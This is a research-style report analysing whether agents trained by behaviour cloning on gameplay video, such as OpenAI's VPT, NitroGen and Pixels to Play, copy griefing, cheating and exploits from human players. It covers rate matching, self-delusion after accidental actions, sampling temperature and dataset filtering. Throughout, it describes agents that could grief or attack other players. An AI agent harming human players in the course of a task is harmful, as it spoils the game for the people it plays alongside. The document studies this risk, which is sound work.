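# Griefing, cheating and aggression in agents trained on gameplay video

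## How agents learn from gameplay footage, and what counts as misconduct in a game

Game-playing agents are programs that take in the picture on the screen and return button presses. One way to build them is to train them to copy recordings of people playing, which the internet holds in enormous quantity. Some of the players in these recordings wreck other people's buildings, run cheating software, abuse bugs or turn on their own teammates, and an agent that copies the footage may pick up these habits too. The concern comes from experience with language models, which learned insults and slurs along with grammar from internet text. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) expected no direct harm from their own Minecraft agents, but they listed "emulating inappropriate behavior" among the harms to look out for as the method spread, citing a well-known critique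 of large language models.

### From video to actions

The basic technique is behaviour cloning. A recording of play supplies pairs: an observation *o* (what the screen showed) and an action *a* (what the player pressed at that moment). Training adjusts a model, the policy, until it gives high probability to the action that the human took in each recorded situation. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log π(*a*ₜ | *o*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

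where π is the policy and the sum runs over the moments *t* of the recording. The observations stop at the present moment because an agent in a live game cannot look ahead. Whatever the demonstrator did counts as the right answer. The formula has no term for the score and none for the rules of the game.

Ordinary gameplay video shows the frames but not the keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues worked around this for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. They paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a program logged every key press and mouse movement. On 1,962 hours of these logs they trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. If the view swings left, the mouse almost certainly moved left. Inferring an action this way is much easier than predicting what a person will decide to do,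 and in their comparison the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as behaviour cloning. On contractor recordings kept out of training, it reached 90.6% accuracy on key presses and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

The team gathered about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, kept roughly 70,000 suitable hours, and used the inverse dynamics model to label every frame with an action. They then trained an agent on the labelled video with plain behaviour cloning. Labelled play from people is expensive to collect, but the method needed only a small amount. In a smaller test, training the inverse dynamics model on more than about 100 hours of labelled play, which cost about $2,000 in wages, did not improve the resulting agent.

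The resulting policy played poorly but had learned many behaviours. In an hour of play it made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also swam, climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself, killed zombies at night, hunted wild animals and took items from chests in game-generated villages. Baker and colleagues mention in passing that it raided villages and hunted more often after further training on recordings of contractors building simple houses. The training did not reward any of this behaviour. Agents can therefore learn from footage to fight and take things, though the targets here were computer-run creatures and unowned chests, and both activities are a normal part of the game.

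Behaviour cloning is often only the first stage. Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error for a reward, and gave points for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The best agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes. They also penalised the agent for drifting away from the cloned policy, because without the penalty it forgot useful skills before those skills led to any reward. The penalty applies to any drift from the cloned policy, so it would presumably also slow the loss of unwanted habits.

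The reliability of the inferred labels matters for the question of misconduct. An accuracy of 90.6% is an average over all keys, and players hold down the forward key much of the time. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) shows that such an average can be high even when a model predicts rarer keys poorly. In the racing game Trackmania, the forward key is four times as frequent as either steering key, so a model that always answered "forward" could score fairly well. The paper's best model reached 93.8% accuracy overall. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed presses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.92 for the forward key, 0.69 for the brake and 0.62 for the rarely used reset key. The model was trained on less than half an hour of Trackmania footage, so these figures are weak evidence about the quality of OpenAI's labels. But scale alone does not seem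 to remove the problem. The paper also cites D2E, a model with a billion parameters, whose keyboard accuracy fell to 63% on Battlefield 6 and 28% on Ogu and the Secret Forest, two games absent from its training. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) makes the related point that errors in inferred actions are concentrated in unusual situations, at the edges of the data.

Although misconduct is unusual in most footage, an inverse dynamics model can probably still label griefing correctly. Breaking down a neighbour's wall in Minecraft takes the same held mouse button as mining stone, so a model that labels the mining correctly should label the wall-breaking correctly too. Errors are more plausible for an exploit that depends on a precise and rare combination of keys, and the policy might then learn a garbled version of it.

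### Systems since VPT

Later teams have kept behaviour cloning but obtained the actions in different ways. *Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to OpenAI's method and extends it to many games. It trains an agent on logged play by paid annotators and on public videos labelled by an inverse dynamics model. When the team replaced nine-tenths of the logged play with labelled video, the policy predicted human actions in unseen recordings clearly better than with the remaining tenth alone, but not as well as with all the logged play. The team informally judged that the agent plays simple Roblox and MS-DOS games at about the level of a novice. Its intended uses include acting as a companion to human players, whom it could harm by griefing.

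*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) gets players' actions from controller displays in the video instead of inferring them with an inverse dynamics model. Some video makers show a small picture of their controller in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. The practice began mainly among speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time, and has since spread to other players. Software finds the controller picture in each video by comparing it with about 300 templates, and a second model reads the buttons and joystick positions. When checked against logged play from six games, the button readings were correct in 96% of frames. The team blanked out the controller picture before training so that the policy couldn't read the actions from it. They then used these labels to train a single policy on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

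The resulting policy is purely reactive. It takes one frame and returns the next sixteen actions, and Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving it more than one past frame. It cannot follow instructions or plan far ahead. They tested it on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, counting how often it completed them. Using a single frame severely limits how the policy can respond to other players, because the frame doesn't show whether another player attacked first or has been an ally for the past hour, unless something on the screen indicates it.

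*Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a system at the other end of the range. It starts from a model that already handles images and language, follows written instructions, and keeps a memory of earlier steps. Its training included over 20,000 hours of play and more than 500 games. The largest share of the game data came from annotators who thought aloud while a program recorded their screen, keyboard, mouse and voice, so the actions were recorded directly rather than inferred from the video. Inverse dynamics is only a side exercise, in which the model names the action that led from one frame to the next. More than 90% of the actions in the recordings repeat the one before, so the ByteDance team halves the weight of an action with each further repetition. This concentrates training on the moments when a player starts doing something else.

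OpenAI's agent, NitroGen and Pixels to Play all learned from footage that people had uploaded for their own reasons, much as language models learned from text that people had written for theirs. The analogy with language models is looser for Game-TARS, because hired players following instructions supplied much of its training material.

### Kinds of misconduct

It is not obvious what counts as bad behavior in a game, so judging whether any of these agents has copied it requires distinguishing four terms.

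Griefing is playing to spoil the game for others, for example by tearing down a house that a stranger spent a week building. Cheating is gaining an advantage by means the rules forbid, typically with aimbots, which aim for the player, or wallhacks, which show opponents hidden behind walls. An exploit is the use of a bug or unintended feature to gain an advantage, whether or not the rules forbid it. The rules of the naval game World of Warships, for example, forbid deliberately exploiting its physics system. Permitted aggression is combat that is an intended part of the game, such as shooting an opponent in a shooter. In this report, misconduct means griefing, cheating and forbidden exploits, but not permitted aggression.

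These definitions are close to those that game companies use. In *Analyzing Codes of Conduct for Online Safety in Video Games at Scale*, Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of such codes into categories, including one for antagonistic play, which covers griefing, and another that combines exploiting and cheating. It is useful here to treat exploiting and cheating separately. An agent that only presses buttons in a match can perform an exploit, because exploits need only the ordinary controls. It cannot run an aimbot, which is separate software, and can at most imitate the aim an aimbot produces.

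Only a minority of games have written rules. Jiang and colleagues found codes of conduct for 350 of the 9,586 multiplayer games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. They looked only for separate, official documents in English, so more games than that have some rule about conduct. The codes that exist may not mention griefing. In every genre the study examined, at least four in five codes address cheating, but antagonistic play appears in 90% of codes for team arena games and only 41% of those for sandbox games, where players build things that others can wreck. The 41% is probably an underestimate, because the study's classifier missed antagonistic play more often than any other category. The study also did not collect the rules that player communities write for themselves. Still, anyone sorting footage from a thousand games into fair and foul play would often have no written rules to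 apply.

Three questions divide these acts in a way that bears on training.

Kinds of misconduct differ in how they affect the player's score. Aimbots and good exploits raise it, sabotaging one's own team lowers it, and destroying a stranger's house usually leaves it unchanged. This matters when a developer trains an agent for results or selects recordings by their results, because both methods will favour misconduct that raises the score and tend to filter out misconduct that lowers it.

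A policy that learns from pixels can connect an act only with what the pixels contain, and a filter applied to the video has the same limit. Footage can show a wall collapsing, but it often doesn't show who owned the wall or what the player intended, and the definition of griefing depends on intent. Jiang and colleagues note that other players sometimes call children griefers when the children merely do not know a community's unspoken norms. The outlines drawn by a wallhack may not appear in the recording either. In that case the footage shows a player who keeps turning towards hidden opponents, and the policy is trained on the turns without the information that prompted them. An aimbot leaves a trace in the sudden jump of the crosshair, which an inverse dynamics model would presumably label as a very fast hand movement.

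One test of misconduct is whether the other players accepted the behavior by joining the game. People who enter a shooter match agree to be shot at, but not to play against someone using wallhacks. Exploits can pass or fail this test, since some communities treat a clever bug as part of the sport and others ban players for using it.

| Act | Does it help the score? | Does it show in the frame? | Have the others accepted it by joining? |
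|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting an opponent in a shooter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tearing down a stranger's house | Usually not | The demolition does; ownership and intent often do not | No |
| Sabotaging one's own team | No, it lowers it | Often, though it can look like poor play | No |
| Using an aimbot | Yes | Only through its effect on the aim | No |
| Using a wallhack | Yes | Only if the recording includes the outlines | No |
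| Exploiting a bug against opponents | Yes | Usually | Depends on the game and its community |

Whether an act counts as misconduct depends on its setting. In a shooter, killing another player raises the score, appears on the screen and is what the players came to do. Jiang and colleagues say the same of aggression in general, which players may expect in a shooter but not in a farming game for children. Now suppose a group is building a town together on a server and has agreed not to fight. The killer presses the same button and the victim falls in much the same way, but no score rises and the victim hasn't agreed to be attacked. Two builders on that server might also arrange a duel over voice chat, which would make the kill acceptable again even though the video would look the same. A policy trained on both shooters and building servers can distinguish the settings by the scenery and on-screen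 display, if it has learned to attend to them, but it cannot recover an agreement that the players made out of view.

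## What the theory of imitation predicts

A policy that cannot distinguish an agreed duel from a murder still has to give both a probability, and the training objective determines what that probability will be. Take a Minecraft server where a group of players keeps villagers, the game's computer-run traders, and where killing one spoils the trade for everybody. Some recordings show a player next to a villager with a sword in hand. Suppose players strike in a fraction *r* of these moments, and the policy gives the strike a probability *q*. Behaviour cloning maximises the average log-probability of what the players did, which here is

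*r* log *q* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *q*).

The derivative with respect to *q* is *r*/*q* − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *r*, so if players strike 3% of the time, the best value of *q* is 3%. A policy that gave the strike zero probability would get an infinitely bad score if even one recording contained it.

The same holds for any number of actions and any length of history. Write *h* for everything the policy has seen so far and *p* for the players' own probabilities. The average log-probability is then

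E[log π(*a* | *h*)] = −H(*p*) − KL(*p* ‖ π),

where H(*p*) measures how unpredictable the players are and KL(*p* ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities lie from theirs. Training can change only the divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when the policy and the players agree. A perfect copy therefore commits misconduct exactly as often as the players did in the same situations. This is rate matching.

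The theory predicts that an agent will match the players' rate only in the same situations, so an agent that spends more time in villages than the players did will strike more villagers in total, even if it matches them at each encounter. The rate is also a share of the footage, so a griefer who uploads ten times as much video as anyone else counts ten times as much. Developers sometimes break the match on purpose. When ByteDance's team reduced the weight of repeated actions in Game-TARS, they made the agent more likely than the players to start a new action of any kind.

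With finite data, the match is only approximate. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning with this objective brings the distribution of whole episodes close to the expert's, provided that the model can represent the expert's policy. The expert need not be skilled, so the result also applies to a griefer. It applies to a group of players treated as a single expert too, if that expert's choices may depend on what happened earlier in the episode. But this type of guarantee is loose for rare misconduct. If the probability of every event differs by at most one percentage point between the model and the players, misconduct found in 0.5% of recorded episodes could occur in anywhere from 0% to 1.5% of the model's episodes.

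Existing agents are far from perfect copies, and their errors can lower the rate of misconduct as well as raise it. OpenAI's cloned Minecraft policy was so much worse than the contractors at making crafting tables that it probably often failed to finish long sequences of actions, although the contractors were not the people in the training videos. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest model, in which each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, so *t* steps in a row succeed with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, an act that needs a hundred correct steps succeeds 37% of the time. One would therefore expect agents to strike with a sword about as often as the players in the footage, but to complete elaborate traps less often.

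### A mixture of players

An average rate conceals who does the striking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of players are griefers, who strike a villager at 40% of opportunities, and that the other 98% strike at 1%, mostly by accident. At the first opportunity the chance of a strike is

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0178, or 1.8%.

Griefers account for 0.008 of the 0.0178 chance of a strike, so by Bayes' rule the probability that the player is a griefer rises from 2% to 45% after one strike. The chance of another strike is then 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.01, or 18.5%. After two strikes, the probability of a griefer is 97% and the chance of a third strike is about 39%. The chance of a further strike cannot exceed 40%, the griefers' own rate.

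A policy can learn these numbers without labels for the players. In the recordings, people who have struck once strike again at 18.5% of their next opportunities, and a policy that takes the history as input gets a better training score by predicting this rate.

The jump from 1.8% to 39% looks alarming, but by itself it adds no misconduct. The probability of a whole episode is the product of the probabilities of its successive steps, and for a mixture of players that product works out as

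P(episode) = Σₖ *w*ₖ P(episode | player type *k*),

where *w*ₖ is the share of type *k*. Sampling one action after another from the perfect copy gives the same episodes as first drawing a player type, with a 2% chance of a griefer, and then playing the whole episode as that type. So the copy griefs in 2% of episodes. Over ten opportunities it strikes 0.18 times on average, the same as the recorded players.

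A policy without memory, such as NitroGen, which sees only a single frame, would strike at 1.8% of opportunities regardless of what it did before, provided nothing on the screen reveals the player's type. The total number of strikes would be unchanged, but they would be spread across more episodes. About 16% of ten-opportunity episodes would contain at least one strike, compared with 11% of the recorded ones, and episodes with four or five would almost never occur.

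Chess gives some evidence that models trained to imitate people learn types of player. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small language models only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million human games. The text did not include the players' ratings, but a simple classifier applied to the larger model's internal activations could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same design. The model learned to estimate skill because a player's skill helps to predict their moves.

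Maia-2, another chess model trained on human games, takes the player's rating as an input and reproduces the mistakes typical of that rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Classifiers applied to its internal states detected 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the final layer, which turns those internal states into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%, so the weak and strong players share nearly all of the network. Neither study looked at conduct, which may not work like skill. If it does, an agent that behaves well through a few dozen test episodes may still contain a griefer's policy that the right history would bring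 out.

### Slips that count as evidence

The balance holds only as long as strikes enter the history at the rate at which players made them. Agents are clumsy, and one that swings at a zombie may hit the villager beside it. That strike enters the history, so the policy then predicts what a player who had struck a villager would do next. If the slip comes at the first opportunity, the rest of the episode follows the griefers' pattern in 45% of cases instead of 2%. Over the next ten opportunities, the agent strikes 1.85 times on average, whereas the recorded players would have struck 0.18 times.

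Slips can happen more than once. If the agent accidentally hits the villager at 5% of all opportunities, on top of whatever the policy selects, it strikes 0.90 times in ten opportunities. If slips left no trace in the history, the figure would be only 0.67. The strike rate also rises during the episode, from 6.7% at the first opportunity to 10.7% at the tenth. In this example, most of the extra damage still comes from the slips themselves, and roughly a third comes from what the policy predicts after them.

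The feedback depends on how often ordinary players have the same accident. The table keeps griefers at 2% of players and 40% of opportunities, and changes only the accident rate for ordinary players.

| Ordinary players strike at | Chance of a first strike | After one strike | After two strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of opportunities | 1.8% | 18.5% | 38.8% |
| 5% | 5.7% | 9.9% | 24.8% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 12.3% | 17.4% |

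One strike on a villager multiplies the odds of a griefer by 40 when players are careful, but only by 4 when they hit a villager at one in ten opportunities. In the second case, a slip by the agent changes little. The problem is therefore worst when a clumsy agent is trained on careful players. Developers might well prefer footage of skilled players for other reasons, but it could make this problem worse.

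*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the general fault, which it calls self-delusion. Its smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows where the prize is. Every recording shows the expert opening a box and finding the prize. An agent that imitates these recordings without the expert's knowledge opens a box at random, then predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box always held the prize in the recordings. The correct probability is still 50%. The agent uses P(θ | *a*), where θ is the location of the prize and *a* the chosen box, when it should use P(θ | do(*a*)). The do marks an action that the agent itself set, without the expert's reasons, so the action carries no information about θ.

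They also simulated a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. The expert knows which one and plays it 60% of the time. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, the copy that treated its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine and mostly kept playing it despite repeated poor results. When the team corrected the calculation, all three runs ended on the best machine.

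The player mixture is in one respect a milder case than the boxes, because a player's type affects the game only through the player's own actions, whereas the prize's location determines what the agent will find. So even a perfect copy of the box-opener becomes inaccurate, but a copy of the player mixture goes wrong only if it slips or otherwise departs from the recorded players.

The correction would hold the chance that the agent strikes the villager at 1.8%, however many times it had already struck. To train such a policy, Ortega and colleagues need an expert who can show, after the agent acts, what they would have done in the position it has reached. Recordings cannot replace the expert, because they show what people did after striking for their own reasons, not what an ordinary player would do after taking over from an agent that had just hit a villager by mistake. The paper leaves open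 how to learn from recordings alone, and more recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) proved that a learner can recover if it practises in the environment during training, as long as its observations eventually reveal the hidden information and early mistakes are reversible. Pure cloning succeeded in some versions of the slot-machine task and failed completely in others, with sharp boundaries between them. It succeeded over a wider range when the expert made more mistakes, which agrees with the table above. On several simulated movement tasks, giving the cloned policies access to the history made them worse.

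Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, come closest to the griefer example, because their hidden variable includes the identity of whoever is acting. A model trained on many agents treats each action as evidence about which agent is acting, and this inference becomes a delusion when the model produced the action itself. They prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions removes these delusions, and they show the improvement in small models on simple artificial games. The proof applies to agents that aim at a reward, where each round of retraining favours the actions that led to it. Retraining that only imitated the agent's own recordings would preserve the accidental strikes and everything that followed them. This remedy should therefore reduce griefing only where griefing lowers the reward.

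The closest evidence from a game on how much this happens in practice again concerns skill. Karvonen's larger chess model won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program. When each game began with 20 random moves, it won 16.7%. Karvonen then added to the model's activations a vector that separates strong players from weak ones, which raised its win rate to 43.2%. The same change added less than three percentage points in games from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests that the random opening made the model predict moves as if the players were weak. This is the same mechanism as in the villager example, with incompetence in place of malice. Odd positions are probably also harder to play, which may be why the win rate only partly recovered.

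Language models show a similar pattern with errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns and planted wrong answers in the record of their earlier turns. The more errors the record held, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reasoned at length before answering were largely unaffected. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions after showing them mistakes earlier in the conversation, and over 75% of their wrong answers repeated one of those mistakes. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), after correctly judging a draft to be wrong, some models did about as well as they did without it, or better, but others still did much worse. None of these errors is a moral one, and a language model may repeat an answer simply because it is there to copy. But the results show that a model's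 own record can make its next output worse, and not only in toy examples.

Removing the agent's memory would only partly break the loop, because a single frame can contain traces of the last action. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes a case from the shooter Doom. One weapon leaves a long blue flash when it fires, so the flash appears in most frames where the player is holding the fire button, and the policy learns to fire in response to it. A villager that flashes red when hit could have the same effect.

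### Which misconduct a policy can copy

Rate matching applies only to actions that are available to the policy and that respond to information in its observations. Much cheating does not meet both conditions.

When a recording lacks the outlines that a wallhack draws, the policy's best prediction of the player's next turn is an average over the places where the opponent might have been:

P(turn | frame) = Σₓ P(turn | frame, *x*) P(*x* | frame),

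where *x* is the hidden position. From this a copy can learn which corners tend to have somebody behind them, as any experienced player does. Beyond that it can only guess. Ortega and colleagues mention a close parallel, a card player who sees the other players' hands. Their delusion would return here too. Having turned left at random, a policy with memory predicts what a wallhack user does after turning left, which may be to shoot through the wall at nobody. The suspicious look of the play might carry over, but the advantage would not. Where the recording does include the outlines, the policy can learn to follow them, but an unmodified game won't draw any.

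An aimbot's aim is easier to copy because the target is usually visible. Agents may not match its precision, though, because they typically work from a shrunken image in which a distant opponent may be a few pixels or vanish.

Some modified versions of Minecraft let a player fly in survival mode, which the ordinary controls do not allow. We can infer how such footage would be labelled from the method of Baker and colleagues, though they did not report this as a finding. Their inverse dynamics model learned from normal play, so it had no examples of hacked flight, and it can output only keys and mouse movements. It would probably label a player's rise into the air as whichever action most resembles rising, perhaps the jump key. The policy would then learn to press jump at such moments, and in an unmodified game it would hop and land. Methods that record the real buttons avoid the false label,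 but pressing those buttons does not make a character fly in an unmodified game.

Which bugs a player can exploit depends on the version of the game. Suppose that old videos show players duplicating items by closing a menu at the right instant, and that the developer has since fixed this bug. A policy trained on the videos can reproduce the key presses exactly and get nothing. It may keep trying, because after each failure the screen still looks as it did just before the recorded players attempted the trick. If the bug is still there, the policy can learn to exploit it as it would learn any other sequence of key presses, though long or precise sequences are harder to copy.

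This leaves griefing, sabotage of one's own team, exploits that work and inhumanly fast aim as the misconduct an agent can best learn from footage. Since the agent cannot see whether a server's players have agreed to such acts, it commits them at the average rate across servers that allow them and servers that don't.

### Choosing the likeliest action

All of this assumes that the agent chooses each action with the probability the policy gives it. Developers can make the agent favour likely actions more strongly by lowering a temperature τ, which replaces each probability *p*(*a*) with one proportional to *p*(*a*)^(1/τ). At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the agent almost always chooses the most likely action.

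Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied the effect in chess. The best possible copy of several players averages their move probabilities. In a simplified setting, they prove that an agent sampling from this average can never beat the best of the players. Lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote, which removes mistakes that only a few players make in a given position. They trained models on games by human players rated no higher than a set limit. With a limit of 1000 or 1300, the models reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001. With a limit of 1500, the model did not surpass its players, which they attribute to less variety in its data. Most of the gain came from a few positions where the vote avoided a serious blunder.

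Lowering τ suppresses rare acts of griefing much as it suppresses rare blunders. At τ = 0.5 the 1.8% chance of a first strike shrinks to about 0.03%, and as τ approaches zero it vanishes. But lowering τ favors common actions whether or not they are right. If 60% of players empty a communal chest whenever they find one, an agent at τ = 0.5 does so 69% of the time, and near zero it always does. The favored action need not have a majority. Suppose 30% of players attack and the remaining 70% divide equally among seven peaceful actions. Attacking is then the most likely single action, so an agent that always takes the most likely action attacks every time.

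Accidental hits can also reverse the benefit of a low temperature. In the original example, the predicted chance of a strike never passes 40%, so an agent at very low temperature would never choose to strike. If the griefers struck at 70% of opportunities instead, two accidental hits would raise the prediction to 69%. The agent would then strike at every opportunity, more often than the griefers it learned from.

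Low temperatures have a further drawback outside chess. A chess move is a whole decision, but OpenAI's Minecraft agent acts 20 times a second, and in any one frame the most likely action is usually to carry on as before. An agent that always took that action might never start chopping a tree. Kanervisto and colleagues, who cloned human play in twelve games, found that sampling from the probabilities worked better than always taking the most likely action. Developers of such agents therefore have a practical reason to keep the temperature up, which preserves rare misconduct along with rare useful actions. Lowering the temperature would also make an agent more likely to continue misconduct it had already begun, because the most likely next action is then to keep holding the attack button. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and demolishing a wooden wall means holding the same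 button.

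## What gameplay datasets contain and what their makers remove

If an agent copies misconduct at roughly the rate found in its footage, its developer needs to know that rate. The papers on OpenAI's Minecraft agent, NitroGen and Pixels to Play do not report it. Estimating it requires knowing how often people misbehave when they play, which of their sessions end up online, and which recordings the developers discard.

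### How common misconduct is among players

*Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (Kocielnik, Li and colleagues, 2024) analysed reports that players of the online shooter Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II filed against each other between 6 and 12 February 2023. Six of its authors worked for Activision, the game's publisher. The paper defines disruptive behavior broadly, and its definition includes cheating, offensive chat and offensive usernames. On an average day, 8.8% of players were reported at least once, and 11.4% of matches led to at least one report. Moderators reviewed about 14% of the reports and acted on about 8% of those they reviewed.

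The game produced roughly 25 reports per 100 matches. If moderators acted on the unreviewed reports at the same rate as the reviewed ones, they would act on about two reports per 100 matches. This estimate is crude because moderators may not have reviewed a typical sample, several reports can concern the same player, and some misconduct goes unreported.

Most of these offences would also be irrelevant to an agent that learns from video. A policy that only presses game buttons cannot copy an insult typed into chat, and Baker and colleagues left free typing out of their Minecraft agent's controls. Among players reported in the first week of March 2023, moderators took 5,655 actions over offensive chat, 5,881 over offensive names and 2,377 over cheating. This breakdown does not list griefing separately. Cheating accounts for about 17% of the listed actions. Applying that share to the estimate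 above gives one valid report of cheating in about 300 matches. A match can have up to 64 players, so cheaters would account for an even smaller share of play time.

The share of players who have ever griefed can be much larger than the share of play that contains griefing. Suppose 20% of players have griefed, but each does it in only one match out of 200. If everyone plays equally often, 0.1% of the individual performances that a dataset might record contain griefing. An agent that perfectly imitated all the recorded play would grief at that rate, even though a survey asking players whether they had ever griefed would find that 20% had.

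Surveys of victims are even less suited to estimating the number needed here. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which 49.3% of players avoided some games because of toxicity, and Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which 56.6% of female players reported online harassment. These figures measure how many people are affected, and a few offenders can affect many. In the Activision data, about 200 of the players whom moderators dealt with on one day in March 2023 had each played with more than 500 others during the previous week.

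Misconduct may also be less concentrated than the villager example in the last section assumed. Kocielnik and colleagues cite evidence that disruptive behavior in games is spread across more people than toxicity or misinformation on social media. If most griefing comes from ordinary players on a bad day, an agent that copied them would be less likely to keep attacking after an accidental hit.

Moderators' decisions are an imperfect guide too. Of the players Activision's moderators cleared of offensive chat in the first week of March, 14.7% were penalized for it later that month. Some had probably offended again, but Kocielnik and colleagues think disagreement between moderators may explain some of the penalties.

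Griefing is harder to judge than chat because it depends on intent, as an older study of the team game League of Legends shows. The game's developer, Riot Games, ran a system called the Tribunal, in which volunteer players voted on whether to punish an accused player. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, collected 1.46 million cases containing 10.9 million reports. These totals are a poor guide to how common toxic behavior was, because a case reached the Tribunal only after hundreds of reports over dozens of matches, and the collection has no matches without a complaint.

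One of the offences was "intentional feeding", which means letting the other team kill you on purpose. It tends to follow a failed vote to surrender, when players who wanted to give up see the rest of the match as a waste of time. Tribunal volunteers could consult the chat log, the scoreboard and comments from the people who had filed the reports to tell it from bad play. Blackburn and Kwak trained a model on 534 features from this kind of material, and it predicted the volunteers' verdict about 80% of the time. A filter given only the video would have less information. Players can also abuse reporting systems. Blackburn and Kwak mention complaints that players of Dota 2, a similar game, used its system to grief innocent people.

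### How uploading changes the mix

Gameplay footage over-represents some kinds of play. Highlight clips are the clearest example, because players save them when something notable happens. The founder of Medal, a platform for sharing such clips, spun out General Intuition in October 2025 to train agents on them. Medal has over 10 million monthly users, who produce about two billion clips a year, according to The Next Web's *General Intuition is raising $300 million to train AI agents*. The World Economic Forum's profile of the company, *General Intuition*, describes each clip as a "unique, action-packed highlight".

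This kind of selection can greatly distort what a policy learns. Take the earlier example, in which players strike a villager at 1.8% of opportunities. Suppose they save 20% of the strikes as clips but only 1% of the moments when they leave the villager alone. The share of strikes among the saved moments is then

(0.018 × 0.20) / (0.018 × 0.20 + 0.982 × 0.01) = 0.27, or 27%.

An agent that imitated the clips perfectly would strike about 15 times as often as the players did, because the clips leave out most of the occasions when nothing happened.

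The saving rates in this example are invented, and selection may work in the other direction for some kinds of misconduct. A prank on a stranger makes an entertaining clip, but a player who uses a wallhack has a reason not to publish the evidence, and one who sulks at the base for twenty minutes has nothing worth saving. Clips therefore probably overrepresent spectacular griefing and may underrepresent obvious cheating. Medal says General Intuition aims to "responsibly explore" models of this kind, but a careful developer would still have to correct for what players choose to save.

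Full-length videos leave out fewer moments of play, but developers still select which videos to collect through their search terms. Baker and colleagues searched for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "minecraft survival guide" and "let's play minecraft episode 1". People who make tutorials have little reason to steal from other players. A search for "minecraft trolling" would have produced a very different collection, so the choice of search terms may have affected the agent's conduct more than anything the team did afterwards.

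Speedrunners, who started the habit of showing the controller on the screen, often use bugs to skip parts of a game, so NitroGen's footage probably contains more exploits than ordinary play does. Most would be harmless where they were recorded, because a player who slips through a wall in a single-player game has no opponents to disadvantage. An agent would cause harm if it used the same trick against opponents in a game that forbids it. Magne and colleagues deliberately mixed casual and competitive play, which should reduce the share of speedruns somewhat.

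The 71,000 hours of raw video came from only 818 people, an average of 87 hours each, so the habits of one prolific uploader can noticeably change how the agent plays a particular game.

### What the filters remove

Developers discard much of the footage they collect. They may be selecting for image quality, usable action labels or skilled play, and removing misconduct only by accident. The published procedures mostly support this hypothesis, but some filters unintentionally make misconduct more common in the footage that remains.

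Baker and colleagues wanted Minecraft footage that resembled the game in which they would test their agent: survival mode, played on a computer with standard graphics and preferably by one person. They rejected videos whose title or description contained any of 15 terms, including "multiplayer". Most of the terms referred to consoles, other versions of the game or material that was not ordinary play.

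Five paid workers then sorted 8,800 still images. An image counted as clean if it showed the health and hunger bars of survival mode and had no logo, webcam picture or similar overlay. The team trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three frames per second of video. They kept videos that were at least 80% clean and extracted the clean stretches lasting five seconds or more. None of these steps depends on what the player is doing, so footage of a player burning down a village would pass if it met the same criteria.

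The ban on "multiplayer" is the rule most likely to reduce griefing, because a single-player world has no human victims. But multiplayer videos can easily get through, because the rule depends on what uploaders wrote. Some search terms were in other languages, including Spanish and Turkish, whose speakers may not use the English word. Minecraft players also commonly shorten "survival multiplayer" to "SMP", which was not among the 15 banned terms. The image classifier would not catch these videos, since the health and hunger bars look the same on a shared server.

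Removing all footage of other players from a dataset prevents an agent from copying griefing, but does not teach it to avoid the same acts. It also removes the players who leave their neighbours' houses alone, so the agent sees no examples of property that belongs to another person. The agent still learns from solitary play to chop wood wherever it finds it and to take items from village chests. On a shared server, it might dismantle a stranger's cabin for the planks.

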